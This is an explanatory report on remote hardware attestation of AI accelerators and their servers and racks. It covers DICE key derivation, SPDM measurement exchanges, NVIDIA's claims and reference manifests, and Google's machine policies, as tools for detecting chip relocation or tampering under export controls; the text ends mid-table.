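# Hardware attestation of AI accelerators: checking a chip's server, rack and location to detect relocation or tampering

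## Why a chip's surroundings matter, and the parts involved

Hardware attestation is a technique for remotely checking a device's identity and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. The device produces a signed statement about itself, and someone else checks the signature. Data-centre operators such as Google use attestation to keep work off machines whose software has changed unexpectedly. Researchers and policymakers have since become interested in using it to check whether exported AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, are still in the location and with the holder that a government approved.

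Export controls apply mainly before a chip leaves the seller. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Exporters check each buyer against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of organisations. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), stated that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to know who held the chips after export. Documents are weak evidence because a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can need years to expose one. Visits can also mislead. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler installed chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Serial numbers are weak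 evidence too, because anyone who has seen one can repeat it.

The gap was still there sixteen months later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls presuppose an ability to verify the end user after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, and that they supply neither. (Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or a user for which nobody authorised its export.)

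### How attestation works

Attestation replaces the number, which anyone can copy, with a private key that nobody can copy if the hardware is sound. The key never leaves the device, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but can't use that key to make a new one. The small piece of hardware that holds the private key is called the root of trust because everything else assumes that it works correctly.

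A signature establishes a device's identity, but checking its firmware takes a further step. As the device starts, the root of trust computes a hash of the code about to run. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 384 bits long in NVIDIA's GB200 rack systems, and a change anywhere in the file gives a different fingerprint. The recorded hash is called a measurement. Outsiders need something to compare it with, so the maker publishes reference values, the measurements that a genuine, unaltered device should produce. NVIDIA warns in *eRoT Measurements* that even the number and order of measurements may change with an update, and that only the values published with each release are authoritative.

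The outsider also needs a certificate chain, which gives reason to believe that a public key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a laptop imitating one. For the security chip in its switch trays, NVIDIA keeps a root certificate authority that certifies an intermediate authority. The intermediate authority certifies each provisioning facility, which certifies the key in each device. Anyone who trusts the root can follow the signatures down to an individual device.

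The verifier is the party that asks for all this and judges the result. It could be the machine's owner, the chip's maker or, under export controls, someone acting for a regulator. Its last requirement is freshness, because a recording of last month's genuine answer would still carry a valid signature. With each request, the verifier therefore sends a nonce, a new random number that the device must include in what it signs.

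The following example is based on NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, part of the documentation for its GB200 racks. Suppose a verifier wants to check one of the switch chips that carry traffic between accelerators.

1. The verifier picks a random 256-bit nonce and sends it to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that manages the equipment around it. The request names the switch and asks for all of its measurements.
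2. The BMC passes the request to the root of trust beside that switch. The two communicate through SPDM, an industry protocol by which components hand over certificates and signed measurements.
3. The root of trust returns the measurements, with a signature that covers both them and the nonce.
4. The verifier fetches the certificate chain and makes four comparisons. The chain must lead to NVIDIA's root, the signature must fit the device's public key, the nonce must be the one just sent, and the measurements must equal the reference values for that firmware release.

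If all four hold, the verifier knows that a root of trust with a genuine key produced the answer after the verifier sent its request, and that the firmware it measured was the published version. The verifier does not have to trust the BMC, which lacks the switch's key and so can lose or delay an answer but cannot forge one. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* therefore treats the BMC only as transport. However, the command line on NVIDIA's switch tray makes the nonce optional, and by default the BMC generates one if the requester leaves it out. A remote verifier that accepts this default cannot be sure the answer is fresh, because it cannot tell when the BMC chose the nonce.

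### From chip to cluster

Accelerators work alongside other components that have their own firmware and often their own keys. A common setup is a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the most widespread kind of accelerator). Each GPU sits with its memory on a module, and the modules plug into a baseboard, the circuit board that connects them to each other and to the rest of the server. NVIDIA's H100 baseboard holds eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, the fabric switches that route traffic between the GPUs. Every GPU connects to all four switches, so any GPU can reach any other at 900 gigabytes per second, which NVIDIA says is more than 14 times the bandwidth of the ordinary expansion bus of the time. GPUs that share a baseboard and its fabric are called siblings. The complete server, which NVIDIA sells as the DGX H100, adds two Intel host processors, storage, network adapters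 and a baseboard management controller (BMC).

Several of these parts can have their own root of trust, either inside the chip ("internal") or as a separate security chip next to it ("external"). The firmware list in NVIDIA's *Version 1.1.1* release notes for the DGX H100 has separate entries for the roots of trust of the host BMC, the system's start-up code and the GPU tray. The H100 also has security hardware inside it. A reply in a developer-forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, describes a chain that begins at an external root of trust "if present" and continues through three small controllers on the GPU. A single server therefore contains several devices that may each be able to attest to their own state, but no device that attests to the whole server.

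In newer systems, the rack has taken over much of the server's role. Each NVIDIA GB200 or GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs in one fabric. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* lists 18 compute trays per rack, or four GPUs per tray, and 9 switch trays, which only connect the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* on node configurations lists two host processors in each GB300 compute tray.

A GB200 switch tray contains six parts that can attest. Five have external roots of trust: the BMC, a reprogrammable chip (FPGA), the tray's small host processor and the two NVSwitches. The sixth is a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that records how the tray's operating system started and signs that record on request. Nine trays contain 54 attesting parts, not counting the GPUs.

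NVIDIA's next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, still has 72 GPUs but fits more switch chips into each switch tray, with four per tray and 36 in the rack. Two GPUs and one host processor form a "superchip", and two superchips fill a tray. The smallest cluster that NVIDIA sells as a standard design joins eight of these racks by Ethernet, for a total of 576 GPUs. A cluster is any group of servers or racks networked closely enough to work on one task. Its edge is much harder to draw than a baseboard's, because an operator can redraw it by moving cables or changing settings.

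### What one chip's answer leaves open

An accelerator's signed response contains its identity and measurements, neither of which changes when someone moves the chip. The response reaches the verifier over a network and shows only that a device holding a certain key replied. That device may not be the one at the expected site, because someone there can relay the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and pass back its valid reply.

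Moving a module from one baseboard to another also need not change its statement about itself, because it keeps its key and can run the same firmware. Other components have only partial information too. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a host processor can detect its local connections but may have no information about the wider cluster, and that a network card or switch has information only about the devices directly attached to it. This matters to them mainly because a developer who has to account for the computation in a training run could leave out some of the chips. The concern for export controls is simpler. If a seller's record shows eight accelerators delivered in one server, valid signatures from all eight do not show that the server is still intact.

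If a verifier has a record of which keys left the factory or the installer together, finding an accelerator among parts from outside its original set is evidence that somebody took a machine apart. If the whole set is still together, the verifier has some assurance about the machine, but it still has to locate it. That means locating one machine instead of eight or 72 separate chips. A landmark, which is a server at a known location that times how long a chip takes to reply, can limit how far away the chip is, but this is a separate measurement that has to be tied to the machine's identity.

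### Six cases

Most of what can happen to an exported accelerator falls into one of six cases, and a check's usefulness depends on what it reveals in each.

| Case | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| An accelerator moves to another server | Its baseboard, switches and siblings, and perhaps its location | Its device key and, unless someone updates it, its firmware |
| A server moves intact | Its location and its outside network | Every key in the server and every link between its parts |
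| A rack moves intact | Its location and its outside network | Every key in the rack, and the fabric that joins its GPUs |
| A technician replaces a part in a repair | One or a few keys, perhaps some firmware | The location, the owner and the other parts |
| A chip stops answering | The verifier receives nothing | Unknown |
| A chip stays in place while a barred user rents it | The person giving it work | The keys, the basic firmware, the links and the location |

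The table includes repair because it looks much like theft. In both cases, an accelerator disappears from a baseboard and another may take its place. They differ in where the old one went and who can vouch for that. Missing parts are also normal in large clusters. O'Gara and colleagues describe the failure rate of chips and networking equipment there as "non-negligible", and warn that any scheme tied to a fixed set of chips has to handle replacements. NVIDIA says that the switch trays in a Vera Rubin rack can be removed while the system runs, and that the rack keeps working when only partly filled.

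A missing reply is even harder to interpret. The chip may have burnt out, a network administrator may have closed a port, or the chip may be on its way to a third country. Google reports that most attestation failures in its own fleet come from bugs in software rollouts. A missing reply is different from a failed check, but it too is more likely to have an ordinary cause than to indicate smuggling. A regulator that treated every unresponsive chip as smuggled would spend most of its time on false alarms, while one that ignored missing replies would let smugglers evade detection by unplugging the machine.

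Unlike the other five cases, rental doesn't involve moving or changing any hardware, so every statement about the hardware remains true even though the wrong person benefits. Detecting it requires checking the customers or the work the chip does.

### The open problem of 2024

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists technical questions on which AI regulation depends, including remote attestation for "disaggregated machines", or computers whose parts have separate roots of trust. The aim is to verify which AI chips belong to the same cluster, partly so that buyers can show compliance with export controls. The paper leaves open how this would work, especially for machines that mix different kinds of device. It also outlines two ways to confirm that a large batch of chips has not been resold or dispersed. The chips could attest to one another directly,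 or a verifier could set a computing puzzle that only a large number of machines in one place could finish in time. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop, added the question of whether there is a secure way to update the list of permitted chips when broken hardware needs replacing.

Google's system, which Reuel and colleagues cited, provides part of an answer. It already queried every root of trust in a machine and compared the responses with a machine policy, a signed list of the components the machine should contain and the firmware each should run. However, Google has an advantage that no regulator shares, because it runs the machines, keeps the record of every part swap and writes the policy itself.

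For equipment that customers own, NVIDIA now documents attestation of the separate parts of its switch trays. Outside developers have also built on its tools. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announced free software that collects attestations from two generations of GPU and from NVSwitches, and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA claims that a customer can verify processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and the running workload across a whole rack. This is NVIDIA's description of its own product, and it concerns a customer who wants to trust a rack, which is an easier problem than satisfying a regulator who distrusts the rack's owner.

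Progress has been greatest in checking whether each part is genuine and runs the expected firmware. Methods for checking which parts share a fabric are much less settled, particularly across different makers' equipment or beyond a single rack. None of these tools determines a machine's geographic location.

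## How one accelerator proves its identity and firmware

Any check of a whole server depends on the evidence its individual chips can provide. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, is a well-documented example. NVIDIA gave it attestation for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a GPU and keeps data secret even from the machine's operator. Before sending any data, the customer wants evidence that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is sound. A regulator can use the same evidence to help detect relocation or tampering.

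### Two keys and five certificates

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how NVIDIA gives each H100 its own key pair in the factory. NVIDIA burns the private half, the identity key, into the chip's fuses, which are tiny circuit elements that can be written only once. It keeps and certifies the public half, and destroys all other copies of the private half. Outsiders can't verify that those copies were destroyed, and anyone with a surviving copy could imitate the chip from an ordinary computer.

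The H100 does not sign attestations with its identity key. At each full reset it derives a second private key, the attestation key, for that job, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study presented at the MLSys machine-learning conference in 2026, traced the resulting certificate chain on a working H100. It has five certificates:

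- The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key.
- The device identity certificate identifies this particular GPU.
- The provisioner, model and root certificates connect the GPU to NVIDIA.

The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates. The other three come from the driver, the program the server's operating system uses to control the GPU.

The H100 also uses secure boot to restrict which firmware it runs. Its Foundation Security Processor, one of several small controllers on the chip, checks NVIDIA's signature on the next controller's firmware before that firmware can start. This blocks firmware that NVIDIA never signed, but an outsider still can't tell which of NVIDIA's many signed versions is running, and an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. The chip therefore also has to report measurements.

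### Why changed firmware changes the key

A signed firmware hash does not prove which firmware is running if every version can use the same signing key, because a malicious version could sign the genuine version's hashes. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, solves this by making the key depend on the firmware. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* notes that a simple HMAC, a hash computed from a secret and a message together, is enough to implement it. Nobody can compute the HMAC's output without the secret, and the output does not reveal the secret.

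Let S₀ be the device secret in the fuses, F₁ the first piece of firmware that can change, and H(F₁) its hash. Permanent start-up code in the chip computes a new secret:

S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(F₁))

It then locks S₀ and passes only S₁ onward. If F₁ goes on to load another program, F₂, it repeats the step with the secret it received:

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(F₂))

The chip generates a key pair from the new secret. The code that did the measuring signs a certificate for the public half, and includes the hash of the firmware in that certificate. (Real designs often feed in settings as well as code, and the details of what goes into the hash take up much of Google's document.)

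If an attacker changes one bit of F₁, its hash changes, and so do S₁ and the key pair. The altered firmware can't compute the old S₁, because that requires S₀. It can't use the old certificate either, because signatures made with the new key won't verify with the old public key. It can only present a new certificate containing its own hash, which the verifier will not find among the reference values.

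A legitimate update changes the key in the same way, so a new key does not by itself indicate tampering. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, uses the term "certificate deactivation" for cases where a change in the input to a device's identity key produces a new key pair. The verifier distinguishes an update from an attack by looking up the new measurements.

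DICE measures firmware as it loads, so it does not detect an attacker who later exploits a bug in genuine firmware. The hash stays the same, and the attacker may be able to extract the real S₁. Once the maker fixes the bug, though, the corrected firmware has a different hash and therefore a key that the attacker never had. A verifier that requires the new version can reject anything signed with the stolen key.

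The H100 follows the same principle. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives the attestation key from its fused secret and certain firmware measurements. The identity key stays fixed, so a verifier can recognise the same GPU before and after an update. NVIDIA's network adapters also use both permanent and temporary credentials. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the factory puts one certificate in the ConnectX-9's write-protected memory, while the adapter generates others at each start and keeps them in volatile memory.

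### The exchange between verifier and GPU

SPDM is the protocol a responder uses to send certificates and measurements to a requester. On an H100 server, the requester is part of the NVIDIA driver, and the responder runs on a controller inside the GPU.

1. The verifier generates a nonce of at least 128 bits and sends it to software on the server, which passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks for the GPU's certificates. SPDM's name for this request is GET_CERTIFICATE.
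3. The driver sends the nonce with a request for measurements. The GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions.
4. The verifier checks the certificate chain, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in place of the one the driver supplied. It also asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
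5. The verifier checks that the signature on the report fits the attestation certificate and that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier uses the version numbers in the report to fetch two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files in which NVIDIA publishes reference values. One is for the driver and the other for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored with the GPU. After checking the signatures on the manifests, the verifier compares the 64 records with the values they allow.

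The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate to protect against a driver controlled by an attacker. Such a driver could forge a complete certificate chain, including a false root, but it could not make that chain lead to the real root.

The name "driver manifest" can mislead, because the driver runs on the host processor. A developer raised this on NVIDIA's forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, asking what the GPU is measuring. It is probably the GPU firmware packaged with the driver, since Gu and colleagues found that the driver loads such firmware into the GPU at start-up. If so, a matching "driver" measurement is evidence about code on the GPU, and much weaker evidence about the software on the server.

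### What the result contains

NVIDIA's verification software reports these checks as a list of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines 31 claims per GPU in version 3.0 of the format. The table covers the most important ones and omits the prefix "x-nvidia-gpu-", which many of the names share.

| Claim | What a good value establishes |
|---|---|
| ueid | Which individual GPU answered |
| hwmodel | The chip's design, such as GB100 |
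| attestation-report-cert-chain | The GPU's certificates are valid, and NVIDIA has not revoked them |
| attestation-report-signature-verified | The GPU's attestation key signed this report |
| attestation-report-nonce-match | The GPU signed the report after receiving the nonce |
| attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | The firmware identifier in the certificate agrees with the report |
| driver-rim-signature-verified and vbios-rim-signature-verified | The reference values carry a valid signature |
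| measres | The GPU's measurements match the reference values |
| secboot and dbgstat | Secure boot is on and debugging is off |
| switch-pdis (optional) | Which NVSwitch connections the GPU reports |

The firmware identifier in the result comes from DICE. It ties the key that signed the report to the firmware listed in the report, so an attacker can't combine a certificate issued for one version with measurements from another. The debugging claim matters because debugging tools can give an operator access to the inside of a chip even when its firmware is genuine.

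Intel (2026) has published a sample result from Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks Intel processors and passes GPU evidence to NVIDIA. The sample covers two GPUs of the Blackwell generation, Hopper's successor. The GPU certificates expire on the last day of 9999, so in practice NVIDIA can withdraw trust in a chip only by revoking a certificate. The certificates for the reference manifests expire in late 2027. NVIDIA's definitions can also lag behind its products. The documentation defines one claim as confirming that the GPU is an Ampere or Hopper model, yet the claim is "true" for both Blackwell chips.

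A separate claim gives the overall result as true or false, which may be all a customer needs before sending confidential data. The ueid is more useful for export enforcement, because a regulator can compare it with a record of who bought that chip. No claim gives the GPU's location, owner or workload. The only claim about what surrounds the chip is an optional list of switch connections, which Intel's sample does not include.

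Intel's service accepts reports from up to eight GPUs in one request, and in the sample both GPUs' reports used the same nonce. But the request is only a list of separate reports, so anyone with access to two machines could include reports from both.

### Remote and local checking

The verifier can check the GPU's evidence locally or have NVIDIA check it. NVIDIA recommends its cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), under the heading *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The customer's software sends NRAS the GPU's report, its certificates and the nonce. NRAS makes the comparisons and returns a token, a short signed file containing the claims. Anyone with NVIDIA's public key can confirm that the token is authentic, even if they received it from the machine's operator.

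That makes the remote service convenient for a regulator, but the regulator must still choose the nonce itself and check that the token contains it. In the workflow that Nertney describes, NVIDIA's software generates the nonce. If that software runs on the operator's machine, the regulator has the same doubt about freshness as when the BMC chooses the nonce. NRAS rejects a nonce that it has already seen from the same GPU within 24 hours. However, each server instance keeps this record in its own memory, so under the 2023 design a repeated nonce is certain to be rejected only if it reaches the instance that handled the first request.

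With local checking, the verifier's own computer does the comparisons. This suits sites that don't want to depend on NVIDIA's attestation service at the moment of the check, but Intel states that its local verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference manifests and certificate status. A site with no outside connection has to store copies of this data, and Nertney warns that stored revocation data can become outdated.

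"Local" also doesn't specify whose computer runs the verifier. A GPU's owner could modify a verifier on its own server to approve anything, so a regulator should ignore a "pass" from that server. The regulator could instead ask for the signed report and run the verifier on its own computer. This would be as sound as using the remote service, provided the regulator has current reference values, because the GPU's signature protects the report in transit.

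Remote checking also gives NVIDIA information. According to the privacy notice for its manifest service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identity of the GPU. Its records could therefore link a chip to the IP address from which somebody requested a check. That address is only a weak clue to location, but the attestation result does not include it.

### Caliptra and AMD

NVIDIA designs, certifies and judges its own roots of trust, and keeps much of the design secret. Caliptra is an alternative whose circuit design and firmware are public. The Open Compute Project launched it in 2022 as a root of trust that companies could build into their own chips, and intended it for GPUs among others, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022). Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group (2023) to assess Caliptra in August and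 September 2023.

The current draft of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification uses DICE throughout. Caliptra uses a secret seed in each chip's fuses to derive an initial device identity, then an identity that the owner can renew, and then keys for two layers of its own firmware. The renewable identity lets a buyer of used equipment stop using the previous owner's credentials. However, a regulator enforcing export controls could lose track of a resold chip if it had recorded only the renewable identity, so it would need to record the initial one.

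Even with an open design, a buyer has to trust whoever put the secret into the chip, because the specification treats factory security as critical but outside its scope. Caliptra also depends on the surrounding chip, which in the simpler mode measures its own firmware and sends the results to Caliptra to store and sign. If the measuring code reports false results, Caliptra signs them. The specification lists this threat but gives no mitigation beside it.

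Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) list ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, for newer versions of Caliptra. This gives them an advantage over the H100 for equipment with a long life. The H100's identity key is burned into fuses, so it can't be replaced, and it uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break.

AMD's documents describe a third arrangement for its server processors, which also have an attestation key tied to both the individual chip and its firmware. The verifier downloads the matching certificate from AMD, according to a page on the wiki of the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, whereas an H100 GPU signs that certificate itself. For the MA35D, a video accelerator card, AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes an exchange much like NVIDIA's, in which the verifier obtains measurements over SPDM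 and compares them with a signed reference file. Some of these measurements are version numbers instead of hashes. They are easier to read but prove less, because altered firmware could report the same number unless something else ties that number to the code.

### How much outsiders could confirm

Most knowledge of the H100's attestation comes from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined how much of this they could reconstruct independently. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by its closed software, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's papers and patents. Their server had eight H100s, but they tested only one because the server's version of confidential computing did not support several GPUs at once.

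Gu and colleagues could extract the certificates and attestation reports and follow all of the verifier's checks, but they could not observe the GPU's internal work. It is unclear, for example, which controller produces the attestation. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, it is the Foundation Security Processor, but according to the company's patents, it is another controller, SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts the whole GPU, but someone judging how hard the identity key would be to steal would want to know which controller can read it.

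The researchers also tested how much access the host still has to the GPU when confidential computing is on. They read all 16 megabytes of the address range through which a host normally reaches the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time. The reads returned data from 7.94% of locations with confidential computing off and from 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what these locations do, so the researchers could not judge whether leaving them open is safe.

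Their other findings concern the secrecy of customers' data. Some information about commands passes between the driver and the GPU unencrypted, and an attacker could alter parts of it. None of the problems they report lets anyone forge an attestation, but their work does not rule out forgery, because the code that handles the keys is closed-source. The evidence that the H100's attestation key depends on its firmware is therefore NVIDIA's account and certificates consistent with it.

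The system's purpose also limits its use in enforcement. Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an adversary who detaches and reattaches GPUs. Confidential computing is supposed to protect a customer's data despite such changes, and has no need to report them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, adds that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. An owner who intends to smuggle a chip, however, has physical possession of it and plenty of time.

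### What the proof settles after export

The ueid in each attestation result identifies the GPU. The rest of the result can stay the same even if someone moves the GPU, its server or its rack, or rents the GPU to a barred user.

When a technician replaces a GPU, attestation shows which GPU the replacement is and that it is genuine, but not what happened to the one removed. If the owner reported the removed GPU as scrapped and its ueid later appears in a fresh, valid result, the regulator has strong evidence that the report was false. The regulator can get this evidence only if the chip's new holder submits to a check.

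## Checking the baseboard and the other components of a machine

A GPU's signed report covers only the code that runs on the GPU. Altered firmware in the host processor, the BMC or a network card could interfere with the GPU's traffic or give a false inventory of the machine. To assess the whole machine, a verifier has to check these parts as well.

### Why a machine has many roots of trust

Google Cloud recommends that each processor's root of trust measure the first changeable code the processor runs, and that every later program be measured before it starts. The main processor's root of trust can't do this for a network card that loads its own firmware, so Google's example machine has a separate root of trust for a network card in an expansion slot.

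This division lets a technician replace a card without changing the keys in the rest of the machine. However, the verifier then receives several separate statements and needs some other way to tell whether any are missing and whether they all come from one machine.

### What the parts of a switch tray sign

NVIDIA lists what each of the six attesters in a GB200 switch tray signs.

| Attester | What it attests to | Route to the verifier |
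|---|---|---|
| Root of trust beside the BMC | The BMC's firmware | BMC or the tray's operating system |
| Root of trust beside the FPGA | The file that configures the FPGA's circuits | BMC or operating system |
| Root of trust beside the host processor | The host's start-up firmware | BMC or operating system |
| Two roots of trust, one beside each NVSwitch | That switch's firmware | BMC or operating system |
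| TPM | The operating system's boot loaders and some start-up settings | Operating system only |

The security chip next to an NVSwitch responds to attestation requests for the switch. The chip checks the two flash memories that hold copies of the switch's firmware, then signs hashes of both copies and of its own firmware. The signing key identifies the security chip, not the switch, so in principle a skilled workshop could replace the switch without changing the key.

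NVIDIA includes the switch chip in the newer Vera Rubin rack among the devices that support SPDM attestation. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists the hashes the chip reports, including one for the firmware of a security controller inside it.

According to NVIDIA, each security chip on the GB200 tray returns 64 measurements, but the current layout has reference values for only 28 of them. These 28 cover firmware hashes, the fuses that prevent a return to old firmware, and the number of times someone has installed a debug token, which can give access to debugging functions. Another 24 are reserved or no longer in use. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore the last 12, which include version numbers, build dates and the security chip's serial number.

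### Collecting the answers

A remote verifier can obtain the security chips' signed measurements through Redfish, an industry-standard web interface for managing servers. The BMC runs the Redfish service on its own network port. According to NVIDIA, the verifier logs in and requests a list of the components that can attest, and the BMC returns five names. When the verifier requests a component's measurements, the BMC starts a task to collect them and returns an address for tracking its progress. The verifier downloads the signed measurements when the task finishes.

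The BMC can't supply the TPM's answer. For that, the verifier has to go through the tray's operating system, which has two management ports of its own, and request a "quote", a signed statement of what the TPM has recorded. The TPM keeps its records in platform configuration registers (PCRs). As the tray starts, the firmware measures each new piece of code and sends the TPM the resulting hash, m. The TPM then combines m with the register's old value:

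PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Software can add to a register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every piece of code in the sequence and on the order of the pieces.

NVIDIA (2025) provides reference values for only two registers: PCR 0 (core start-up firmware) and PCR 7 (secure-boot settings). It provides none for PCR 4, which covers the boot loaders. An owner can record the PCR 4 value of a tray it trusts and check for later changes, but a regulator seeing the tray for the first time has no earlier value to compare.

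### What a compromised BMC could do

A compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) can withhold a component's response but can't forge or alter it, because it lacks the component's key. The security chip beside the BMC also measures the BMC's firmware and signs the result, so the BMC passes on evidence that its own firmware has been changed.

The BMC could also leave a component off its list of attesters, since no root of trust signs that list. A verifier that already knows which keys to expect would notice a missing name or answer, but not whether the BMC had relayed a request to an expected component in another building.

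In some servers, such as HPE's, the management controller itself uses SPDM to authenticate other components, and outside software can view the details through Redfish. This helps an owner who wants the server to detect a counterfeit card on its own. But a regulator who accepted the controller's conclusion without seeing the signed evidence would have to trust a device that the server's owner administers.

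### How NVIDIA shares its reference values

NVIDIA distributes the reference values for these components as CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) files. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the files follow draft 06 of the IETF's CoRIM specification and may change once the IETF finishes it. Each file contains one or more CoMIDs, each of which lists the expected values for a particular kind of component. The verifier checks the file's signature, picks the CoMID that fits the component and compares only the measurements listed there.

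For the switch tray, NVIDIA provides one CoRIM for each of three firmware update packages. The BMC's package also contains firmware for the FPGA, so owners normally have to update the two together to match the reference values. After an update, the tray takes a few minutes to copy the new firmware into its second flash memory. During that time, a sound tray can fail the comparison because the reference values assume that both copies match.

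NVIDIA says its role for networking products is to vouch for devices and supply reference values, which others can use to build their own verifiers. A regulator could therefore run its own verifier for the switch tray. It would still rely on NVIDIA for the identities, because NVIDIA doesn't support anyone else's attestation certificates for the tray's external roots of trust.

### The compute tray

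Compute trays matter more for export enforcement because they contain the GPUs. NVIDIA describes the trays' other attesters across several documents. Its DGX GB200 user guide gives commands for two management controllers in each compute tray, the ordinary BMC and the Host Management Controller. The latter appears to manage the board that carries the GPUs. Each controller has its own external root of trust.

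NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* lists BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 network devices in a GB200 compute tray, and both can also attest, using SPDM. A BlueField is almost a separate computer, with its own Arm processor and BMC. NVIDIA gives it two attestation targets, an internal root of trust that covers the Arm processor and network functions and an external one that covers the BlueField's BMC. To check a compute tray, a verifier would have to assemble its own list of every component that should attest, including the GPUs.

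The user guide also contains commands that look like attestation but provide much weaker evidence. One retrieves the firmware version of every component from the BMC, and another retrieves the type of signature on the BMC's own firmware. The BMC returns both results in plain text, without a nonce or a signature from a root of trust, so altered BMC firmware could return the expected text. These commands are useful for an owner's inventory, but a regulator should rely only on the signed measurements.

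### Google's machine policy

Google's machine policy supplies the list of what should answer. For each root of trust in a machine, according to Google Cloud's description from May 2024, the policy contains:

- the root certificate to which its signatures must lead
- its unique hardware identity
- the firmware it should be running
- the measurements it should report for each stage of start-up
- a name, and an identifier for its physical position, which Google's automated repair systems use.

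The policy as a whole has a signature and a revocation serial number. When technicians assemble or repair a machine, Google records the roots of trust it should now contain. Google's management software combines this record with a list of the software the machine should run, then generates and signs the policy.

Google then stores the policy on the machine it describes, for reliability. The verifier is usually the job scheduler, which assigns work to machines and has to keep running even if a central database fails. Although the policy is stored on the machine being checked, any change to it would invalidate its signature.

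The signature alone would not stop someone from reusing an old policy, because Google signed that too. Google therefore revokes the old policy when a machine's intended parts or software change. It sends revocation lists to the verifiers in advance and puts the public keys for checking policies into each machine's operating-system image, so a verifier can check a policy without contacting an outside service.

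The check has three stages:

1. The verifier fetches the policy from the machine, checks its signature and confirms that Google has not revoked it.
2. It challenges every root of trust in the machine.
3. It compares the answers with the policy. Each must come from the exact device listed, running the listed firmware, and must contain the expected measurements.

A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials, which its jobs need to do anything significant with networked services. If a machine fails, Google gives it no customer work until it passes, and the repair system tries to reinstall its software.

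The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a verifier must be able to grant or withhold privileges, because attestations that go into a log nobody reads do nothing for security. Google can withhold work from its own machines when they fail a check, but a regulator has no such control over a server abroad and would need some other way to attach a consequence to a failed check.

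### One server and three events

Suppose a server contains a BMC, a host processor, a network card and two GPUs. Its current policy has serial number 41 and lists the following parts. (A real policy would have long identifiers in place of the letters and hashes as well as version numbers.)

| Position | Identity | Expected firmware |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | A | 3.2 |
| Host processor | B | 7.0 |
| Network card | C | 5.1 |
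| GPU slot 1 | D | 9.4 |
| GPU slot 2 | E | 9.4 |

In the first event, nothing has changed. The verifier confirms that policy 41 is valid and sends its five challenges. A, B, C, D and E all report the expected firmware, so the server passes.

In the second event, GPU E breaks and a technician replaces it with GPU F. The operator records the repair, revokes policy 41 and issues policy 42, which lists F in slot 2. The server passes under the new policy. If the verifier had sent its challenges after the repair but before the operator issued policy 42, the server would have failed, because policy 41 still required E. Someone who later removed F could not hide the removal by reinstalling E and restoring policy 41, because the verifier would find policy 41's serial number on the revocation list.

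In the third event, the server is back in its original state under policy 41. A thief removes GPU E and installs GPU G, a genuine GPU of the same model with the right firmware. Nobody records a repair, so policy 41 stays in force. G's certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, its signature is valid and its measurements match the reference values. The server still fails the check because G is not E. It would also fail if the thief left the slot empty, since the verifier would get no response from E.

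| Event | Are all the parts genuine, with the right firmware? | Are they the listed parts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
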